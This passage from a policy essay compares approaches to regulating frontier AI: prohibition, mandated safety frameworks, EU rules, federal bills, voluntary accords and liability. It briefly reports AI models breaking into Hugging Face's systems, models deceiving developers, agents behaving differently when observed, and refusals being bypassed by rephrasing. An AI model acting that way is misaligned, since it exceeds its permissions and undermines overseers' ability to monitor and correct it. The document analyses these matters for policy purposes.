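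### From "no guarantee" to "do not build"

A prohibition would be easier to defend if someone could show that safe advanced AI is impossible. Yao (2025) claims to show this in *The Alignment Trap*. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because nobody can write down all the rules for acting well in the real world. Yet teaching a system those rules requires comprehensive examples, which nobody could assemble without already knowing all the rules. Yao adds that safety engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, and concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical".

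Yao's argument is too broad. By its standard, an airliner would not be a safety-critical system, since the FAA certifies airliners without exhaustive testing or a figure for crew error. A spam filter learns from samples even though nobody has listed every possible spam message, but it makes some mistakes. Yao's reasoning may therefore rule out perfect safety, but that is not what engineers mean by "safety-critical".

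Yao also offers mathematical theorems, but some support much less than the paper claims. One purports to show that safe systems occupy zero volume among all possible systems, so training would never find one. But a network that refuses every request by a wide margin is safe, though useless, and it will still refuse after a slight change to its weights, so all the networks close to it are safe too. Yao's own simulation drew 50,000 simple decision rules at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) met its safety threshold. If safe rules had zero volume, the simulation would almost certainly have found none.

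Another theorem concerns the difficulty of checking that a system is safe. It allows for some failures, but only at a rate below the smallest possible rate above zero. For a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs, all combinations being equally likely, that smallest rate is about one in 10³⁰. Yao applies the result to a target of one failure in a billion, which is far too lenient for the theorem to cover. (What anyone can prove about real systems is a separate technical question.)

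The paper's arithmetic is more troubling. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a second and one in a billion is catastrophic, a catastrophe will occur about every 11.6 days. A tiny failure rate may therefore be intolerable in a system that works fast and runs in many copies. The calculation assumes that nothing outside the system catches the bad decision, but it shows why a regulator should ask how often a system acts as well as what share of its decisions fail.

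Even Yao's paper ends with a choice between limiting capability, accepting a risk that nobody can verify, and looking for new safety methods, rather than concluding that nobody should build advanced AI. That choice depends on how bad a failure would be and what society would give up by avoiding it, so theorems cannot settle it.

Society accepts many technologies without a guarantee of safety. No airline can prove that a pilot will never crash on purpose, as a Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015, killing 150 people. US regulators licensed nuclear plants for about two decades before they could calculate the risk of an accident. If the lack of a guarantee justified a ban, airlines and nuclear plants would have been illegal. Supporters of prohibition can answer that a plane crash kills a limited number of people and investigators learn from it, while reactors have containment buildings. If they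 are right about superintelligence, it would have no reliable containment and nobody would survive an accident to learn from it. The closest precedent is the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists calculated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not, but AI developers have no comparable calculation.

This answer is good for superintelligence but weaker for all models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because people already use such models and the harm so far has been limited. To justify the pause, supporters must also argue that the next models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning. That is possible, and new tests could strengthen or weaken the claim.

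The pause would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, called a ban "a profound mistake" and objected that such AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). When Casar unveiled the bill later that month, he said it would not pause all AI, and he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. Some of these do not need frontier models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its creators win a Nobel Prize, used a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations. The loss to medicine therefore depends on how much of the research needs large general-purpose models, which neither side has estimated.

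### Would rivals stop too?

On 8 October 2026, Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, rejected a moratorium because "China's not going to stop", MeriTalk reports. He thought a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, agreed that slowing down was not an option. He prefers a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

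Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody wins a race to build something that kills everyone. That addresses the fear of falling behind, but a pause in one country would only delay the catastrophe. If American developers are a year ahead and stop, a Chinese developer that continues at the same speed will reach the same point about a year later. The delay might be longer if Chinese developers depend on American research or chips. Advocates of prohibition therefore generally want an international agreement.

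The Sanders–Casar bill would make such agreements American policy and use export controls to hinder development elsewhere, but its domestic pause would not wait for other countries. Casar acknowledged objections to this, including from the tech industry, and argued that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it leaves open what foreign developers would do.

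Advocates say that governments could enforce an agreement by monitoring computing resources. The chips that train a frontier model fill large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they rely on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for essential machines. Governments could therefore record who buys the chips, require owners to keep them in registered data centres, and send inspectors to check what they are running. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody be allowed to keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 outside international supervision. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would need about a century to perform 10²⁵ operations.

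This is a serious answer to the claim that a pause would be unenforceable, though it gets weaker with time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about a thousandth of that in ten years, and a much smaller hidden data centre could train it. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would mean inspecting more ordinary computing. They would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold, and China is working to make its own.

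Arms control offers precedents for both sides. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, whose 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each country inspect the other's sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. An AI treaty would need inspections like those of 1987, so the United States and China would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable data centres. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a start. But Trump told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described AI development as a race the United States was winning.

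## The case for regulating developers' safety practices

A government can regulate how its own developers work without waiting for a treaty with China or a solution to the alignment problem. Supporters of this approach accept that nobody can guarantee how a frontier model will behave, so they want the law to require steps that a developer can certainly take: assessing the risks of its models, publishing a safety plan and following it, letting outsiders check its work, and reporting serious incidents. For example, a company that cannot honestly promise its model will never help a terrorist can still pay biologists to test the model for three weeks before release, and an inspector can ask to see their results.

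Most of the laws that now apply specifically to frontier developers take this approach.

### The argument against waiting

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November 2026 paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Großmann argues that alignment may never be solved and that solving it would not be enough. People disagree about what an AI system should be aligned with, and their values change, partly under the influence of AI. Even if everyone agreed on a fixed target, nobody could guarantee in general that a system would meet it in open-ended use.

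Großmann also argues that aligned systems can still cause harm. In one hypothetical example, a small group of hackers would normally give up on unfamiliar software, but an AI system explains how it works, interprets some logs and adapts the group's existing code. Each answer may be permissible by itself, but together they make the break-in possible. A red line against breaking into computers would not cover this, because the AI system has not broken into anything. The paper also cites an experiment with models trained on the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but followed the principles less well.

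Großmann therefore wants developers and governments to monitor the effects of AI continuously instead of relying on a single certificate. If AI agents began to flood a public agency with applications, for example, the developers and the agency should be ready to respond together. The people who deploy agents should remain accountable for them, and institutions should become better at absorbing harm. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution "risks delaying measures that are already needed".

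The claim that alignment is unsolvable relies heavily on worst-case mathematical results, which Großmann admits do not rule out guarantees for restricted systems. But the policy conclusion requires only that nobody has a solution today. A harder problem is that the same paper gives several reasons why monitoring cannot reliably detect harm, including evidence that it works less well when agents know someone is observing them. Resilience is supposed to make up for what monitoring misses. That is plausible when an agency's website is flooded, since the agency can close it for a week, but much less plausible for an engineered pandemic.

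The paper's recommendations are also broader than the American laws described below. These laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they generally define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Großmann worries a good deal about harm that builds up through millions of small interactions, which these laws mostly don't cover.

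### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

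Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025).

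SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but does not set a maximum level of risk. A more detailed and demanding framework gives the state more promises to enforce, which could encourage developers to be vague, although a vague framework may embarrass them in front of customers and journalists.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt, so the loss of control alone probably would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in to the state.

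New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed this prohibition and made the act similar to California's law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, report on new models, and register with a new state office. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

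Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same 72-hour deadline, or 24 hours in an emergency, and it requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. From 2028, large developers must also undergo an independent audit every year, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. Someone outside the company will then have to examine its records, whereas the California and New York laws rely largely on self-reporting. If a developer's safety plan is weak, though, an audit of compliance may only confirm that the developer followed it.

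California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, addresses who should do such checking. By 2028 a state agency must begin selecting "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law places duties on the agency and these organisations but does not require developers to hire one. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Both laws may matter mainly as preparation, since any later compulsory assessments would need competent assessors.

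### How a developer sets its own limit under the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025 these developers have had to red-team and otherwise evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

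The Act requires developers to mitigate risk but does not set the level to which they must reduce it. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

A developer that signs must consider at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it must divide models into tiers defined in measurable terms, mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify its criteria, and leave a safety margin for testing errors and failed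 safeguards.

After testing a model, the developer compares the results with these criteria. It may proceed if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold or withdraw the model, and then repeat the assessment before going ahead. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, shows what such criteria look like. A model in the lowest tier for biological and chemical weapons gives little advantage over public information. A model in the middle tier gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model in the highest tier can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

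OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a higher tier. It first estimates the "residual risk" with safeguards in place, and if that risk is too high, it will not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, which is a small version of the burden of proof that Russell wants.

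But the framework is much more specific about capabilities than about acceptable risk. It describes the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment", and an outsider could not tell from the tiers alone whether OpenAI would release a given model. Some tiers are also unfinished. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for the risks of AI improving itself, and is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The document is a public summary, so the regulators may have more information.

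The Code is nevertheless the closest that enacted law comes to requiring a particular level of safety. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to release a model, but it does not say when they must withhold one. Under the Code, a developer may release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The developer sets the limit but must justify it to the AI Office, and a company that declared a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe acceptable would presumably breach the Act's duty to mitigate risks. It is unclear how much lower the limit would have to be for the AI Office to accept it.

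### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US federal proposal of this kind is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would place more duties on larger developers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

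A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million that spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would also have to publish a framework, comply with it, and pay for an annual audit. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially done what it promised.

The bill would also have government-licensed assessors check whether the largest developers' promises were good enough. This would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. An assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It could lose its licence for approving models that turned out to fall short, which would give it a reason to be careful.

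The FRONTIER Act defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The bill therefore allows more risk from more useful models, and the amount can be large. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that killed a million people. At about $13 million per life, roughly the value that US transport regulators use, the expected loss would be $13 billion. That is less than the benefits, so the model would pass. *Affirmative safety* gives an illustrative limit for biological weapons of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times stricter.

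It is also unclear what would happen to a model that failed its assessment. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or intended to do about the recommended corrections. The assessor would give an opinion on whether this was adequate, and the developer would have to send the opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted version of the assessment. The bill's penalties apply to failures to hire the assessor, give it access or file reports, but not to failing the assessment itself. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer whose model posed an unacceptable but not imminent risk could apparently go on selling it, unless the department's regulations prevented this.

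The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, prefers uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill grew out of a June draft that would have restricted state laws more broadly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the powers it took from states (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

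Trahan has since moved towards this view. On 19 November she published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By 26 November she had not published a bill based on the outline.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. Under the policy paper behind the draft, these duties would apply only to developers that build very large models and have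 yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

SB 53 uses a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, to define the risks that a developer has to assess and plan for. Anthropic's draft uses the same threshold for that purpose and also to limit when the government could block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act without first getting one.

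The blocking power would therefore not cover a model that might kill 40 people, or one that might help someone make a chemical weapon, unless the danger also fell into one of the listed categories. Legislators may have good reasons for reserving such a drastic power for catastrophes, but a developer that stays below this threshold for emergency intervention has not shown that its model is safe.

Bullock called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so it presumably considers this draft strong enough.

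### What each measure regulates

None of these measures directly forbids an AI system to do anything. The table sets out their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Behaviour, risk level or practice? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Practice: publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Practice of assessors; no duties on developers |
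| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Practice: similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Practice: similar to SB 53, with annual audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties in force since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary | Practice, and a risk level that the developer sets and justifies |
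| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee | Practice, and a risk level that an assessor judges, with no direct penalty for missing it |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Practice, and a risk level for emergency intervention only |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after that. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain while Trump is president. His administration has opposed even modest duties. In February 2026 the White House called a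 Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

### Can a compliant developer release a dangerous model?

A developer could do everything the state laws require and still release a dangerous model. For example, its published framework might commit it to asking each new model 500 questions about biological weapons. A new model refuses every question, an auditor confirms that the developer asked the questions and recorded the answers correctly, and the developer publishes its report and releases the model. A month later, someone finds a phrasing that gets past the refusals.

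This is the main objection to regulating practices, and it is correct. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft, a safety group complained that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". People who want proof before release would add that a published framework and a clean audit may make the public more confident than the evidence justifies.

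Supporters can reply that none of the laws now under discussion would both allow the release of frontier models and guarantee their safety. Demanding a guarantee would therefore amount to a ban on releasing them. If legislators demand nothing, developers may skip even the tests that would have caught obvious dangers. Required tests will not find every weakness, but they will find some, and requiring companies to publish the results makes it harder for them to release a model they know is dangerous.

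Supporters also expect the rules to improve as governments learn from incident reports. Aviation regulators learned much this way, including from near misses in which nobody was hurt. For AI, this depends on how legislators define an incident. A regulator that hears about every loss of control could tighten the rules after an event like the Hugging Face break-in. If developers have to report a loss of control only when it injures someone, the regulator will learn from it only after people have been hurt. That may be too late, because the catastrophes that advocates of prohibition fear would leave no opportunity to revise the rules.

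Congress could answer part of the objection by forbidding the largest developers to release a model until an assessor had found its risk acceptable. That would turn the FRONTIER Act's assessment into a licence, much like Russell's proposal. The assessor would then have to decide, before anyone had used the model, whether its benefits outweighed a risk of catastrophe that nobody knows how to measure.

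## The case for voluntary measures and liability after harm

If nobody can measure a new model's risks well enough to license it, legislators could decide not to license models at all. Some critics of regulation and the Trump administration draw this conclusion. They think binding requirements before release are premature and would let developers choose their own safeguards. Some of them would rely on the courts to make a developer pay if its system does harm.

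### Why wait?

The scientific argument is that a test before release cannot cover the situations a system will encounter afterwards. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) points out that a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not exist at the time of the test. Yao made a similar point about listing failures and concluded that AI could never be safety-critical. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several technology companies, concludes instead that regulators should watch what systems do in use.

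Stoica compares AI systems with people. Everyone is capable of crime, but governments punish criminal acts rather than locking everyone up as a precaution. This comparison supports his view less than it seems to, because governments also restrict people in advance when a mistake could be serious. Two of his own examples, driving and medicine, require a licence. He accepts testing before release as a baseline, so he disagrees with supporters of licensing mainly about how far tests can be relied on.

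Early rules could also lock poor tests into law. A test written in 2023 would probably have involved asking a chatbot dangerous questions and marking its answers. A regulator could learn little from that about whether an agent will break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Legislators could let an agency update the tests, but the agency would need expertise that few governments have.

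Stoica also worries that rules will favour established companies over start-ups and open-source developers. A $5 million assessment is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but takes a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. This is a good objection to a rule that covers every developer, but a weaker one to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties apply only to very large companies.

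Finally, delay has drawbacks, especially if foreign competitors catch up. When Trump put off signing an executive order on AI in May 2026, he mentioned America's lead over China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of it, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). How much this matters depends on how long the delay lasts. If the lead is a year, a month's review would reduce it only slightly, but a requirement that nobody can meet would eventually eliminate any lead.

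### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In its opening section, he attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The order directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

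Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft had already ruled out an approval system of that kind, but it allowed up to 90 days of government access. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The delay in signing reportedly followed calls to Trump from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

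The government may learn a lot from this access, but the order gives it no power to stop a release. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could do well on it and still help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders cannot easily judge the arrangement. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

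The compulsory part of the order applies after a crime. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter some users, but it places no duty on the developer of the model used in the crime.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

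1. set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not break into technical systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

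The commitment on break-ins is close to a red line because it says the controls will "ensure" a result that no developer knows how to ensure.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance.

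The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the libertarian case for this approach. Outside auditors may find faults before anyone is hurt. Companies can choose auditors without waiting for a government to license them, and can change their methods as the technology changes. If a company breaks its public promise, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against it.

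The freedom to choose an auditor is also the accord's main weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, and limit the audit to a narrow question. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would profit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined. It also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

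Even the Cato Institute worries about what the accord omits. A new developer that has not signed may owe nothing. Small companies had no say in rules that courts could later treat as the industry's standard of care, so a voluntary scheme can favour incumbents too. The accord also leaves open what the government may do to a company that falls short. Officials could punish companies with little justification, whereas a statute would at least limit their powers.

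### Have companies kept such promises?

Companies made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023, and they are often said to have kept about 52% of them. That figure apparently comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), whose conference version gives an average of 53.3%. The figure measures what companies had published about their conduct, which may differ from what they did.

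The researchers split eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outside experts to red-team its models, and asked them about each of 16 companies. They used only the companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if those documents contained enough evidence, so it scored nothing for a promise it kept but didn't publicly document.

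This method makes some companies look worse than they were. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, but a careful company has reasons not to publish its defences. (The results section gives 22.9%, which does not fit the paper's other figures: 11 companies scored zero and the best three scored two-thirds.)

Other scoring choices made companies look better. Many earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they had no models that produced any. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the same government consortium. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company had done something that contradicted them.

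The promises were vague enough to make scoring difficult. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 75.6% of them, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. The whole team then settled the rest.

The leading developers published evidence for most of what they had promised, but many other companies did not. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80% and Google 76.7%, while Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming for all the risks named in the commitments.

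The study cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because some companies would have red-teamed their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the company that makes them, and let the public check compliance. The accord improves on the 2023 promises by adding an auditor. But "robust" is no more precise than the earlier wording, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. A company can also drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

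### What liability would add

Liability applies whether or not a company has promised anything. It also appeals to people who want more regulation. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who criticised the accord and called for "robust legal liability" as well as regulation.

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer's lack of reasonable care caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

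Suppose a model has a 1-in-100 chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage, and an extra safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $25 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying. A developer that never has to pay for the damage would save $10 million a year by leaving the safeguard out. If the developer expects to pay for all the damage, buying the safeguard saves it a net $15 million a year on average.

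Under negligence law, a court must decide which safeguards were reasonable, and people who think regulation is premature say that nobody yet knows. Strict liability avoids this question by making the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and a legislature could extend it to frontier models. In the example, a developer that had added the safeguard would still expect to pay an average of $25 million a year, so it would release the model only if it expected to earn more than that. Strict liability therefore gives developers a reason to consider whether to release a model at all, and it leaves estimating the risk to the company that knows most about the model.

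Stoica would combine liability with continuous supervision. Independent assessors would keep examining systems in use, with heavier duties for systems that act more autonomously or affect more people. This should work well for faults that appear gradually. If a customer-service agent leaks a few people's records, an assessor can have the developer fix it before it leaks millions. Stoica would also give legal protection to developers that monitor their systems honestly, disclose incidents and fix faults quickly. That would encourage disclosure, but if the protection shielded developers from paying compensation, it would weaken their incentive to prevent incidents.

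### Where liability fails

Liability deters the largest disasters least, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a disaster would cause $500 billion of damage and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. A safeguard that halves that chance prevents an average of $25 million of damage a year. But if the developer can pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard reduces its own expected payments by only $1 million a year, so liability alone would not lead it to spend $10 million a year on the safeguard. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof".

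Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Drivers must carry it, and a good insurer charges less for a safer car. In the example, though, even $100 billion of cover would make the safeguard worth only $5 million a year to the developer. An insurer would also have to judge whether the safeguard worked before offering a discount. It has no record of AI catastrophes, so it would need much the same tests that critics of regulation consider immature.

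Nuclear power shows the limits of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these now provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. Operators must also have a licence before they run a reactor, so Congress did not rely on insurance alone.

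Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when smaller accidents happen, courts also charge developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for them to pay for. In the example, the developer escapes $480 billion of a loss that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, or $48 million a year on average. If its model caused one minor accident a year from a similar cause, a court could add $48 million in punitive damages to each award. If the safeguard also halved the minor accidents, it would again save the developer $25 million a year. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a court could seldom add $48 million to the award for a $1 million accident.

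Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their loss. An attacker might combine a model's answers with textbooks and help from friends, and someone can run an open-weight model at home without leaving any record with its developer. If victims of the $5 billion cyberattack could prove their case only one time in five, the safeguard would save the developer $5 million a year, and the developer would again leave it out. Legislators can make proof easier. California no longer lets a developer argue in its defence that an AI system acted autonomously. Under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules help less when nobody knows which model was involved.

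Money also cannot revive someone who dies in a pandemic. At the $13 million per life used earlier, a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay. If a system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. People who would rely on liability alone must therefore argue that such disasters are extremely unlikely, even though they also argue that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to regulate it.

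## Can forbidden behaviour be defined precisely enough?

Courts can apply liability rules without an exact definition of harm, because they decide each case after the event, when they can hear witnesses and ask what a reasonable person would have done. A guarantee of safe behaviour needs the definition in advance, because a verifier can only check a system against a written specification, and a developer that trains a model to avoid harm must first decide which sample answers count as harmful. So a word like "harm" may be too vague for a proof even if it is precise enough for a statute.

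### Three tests for a red line

The council members who listed nine possible red lines for the World Economic Forum proposed three tests for a good one. The forbidden behaviour should be measurable (clarity), crossing the line should do severe harm (obvious unacceptability), and the line should apply in the same way across contexts, places and times (universality).

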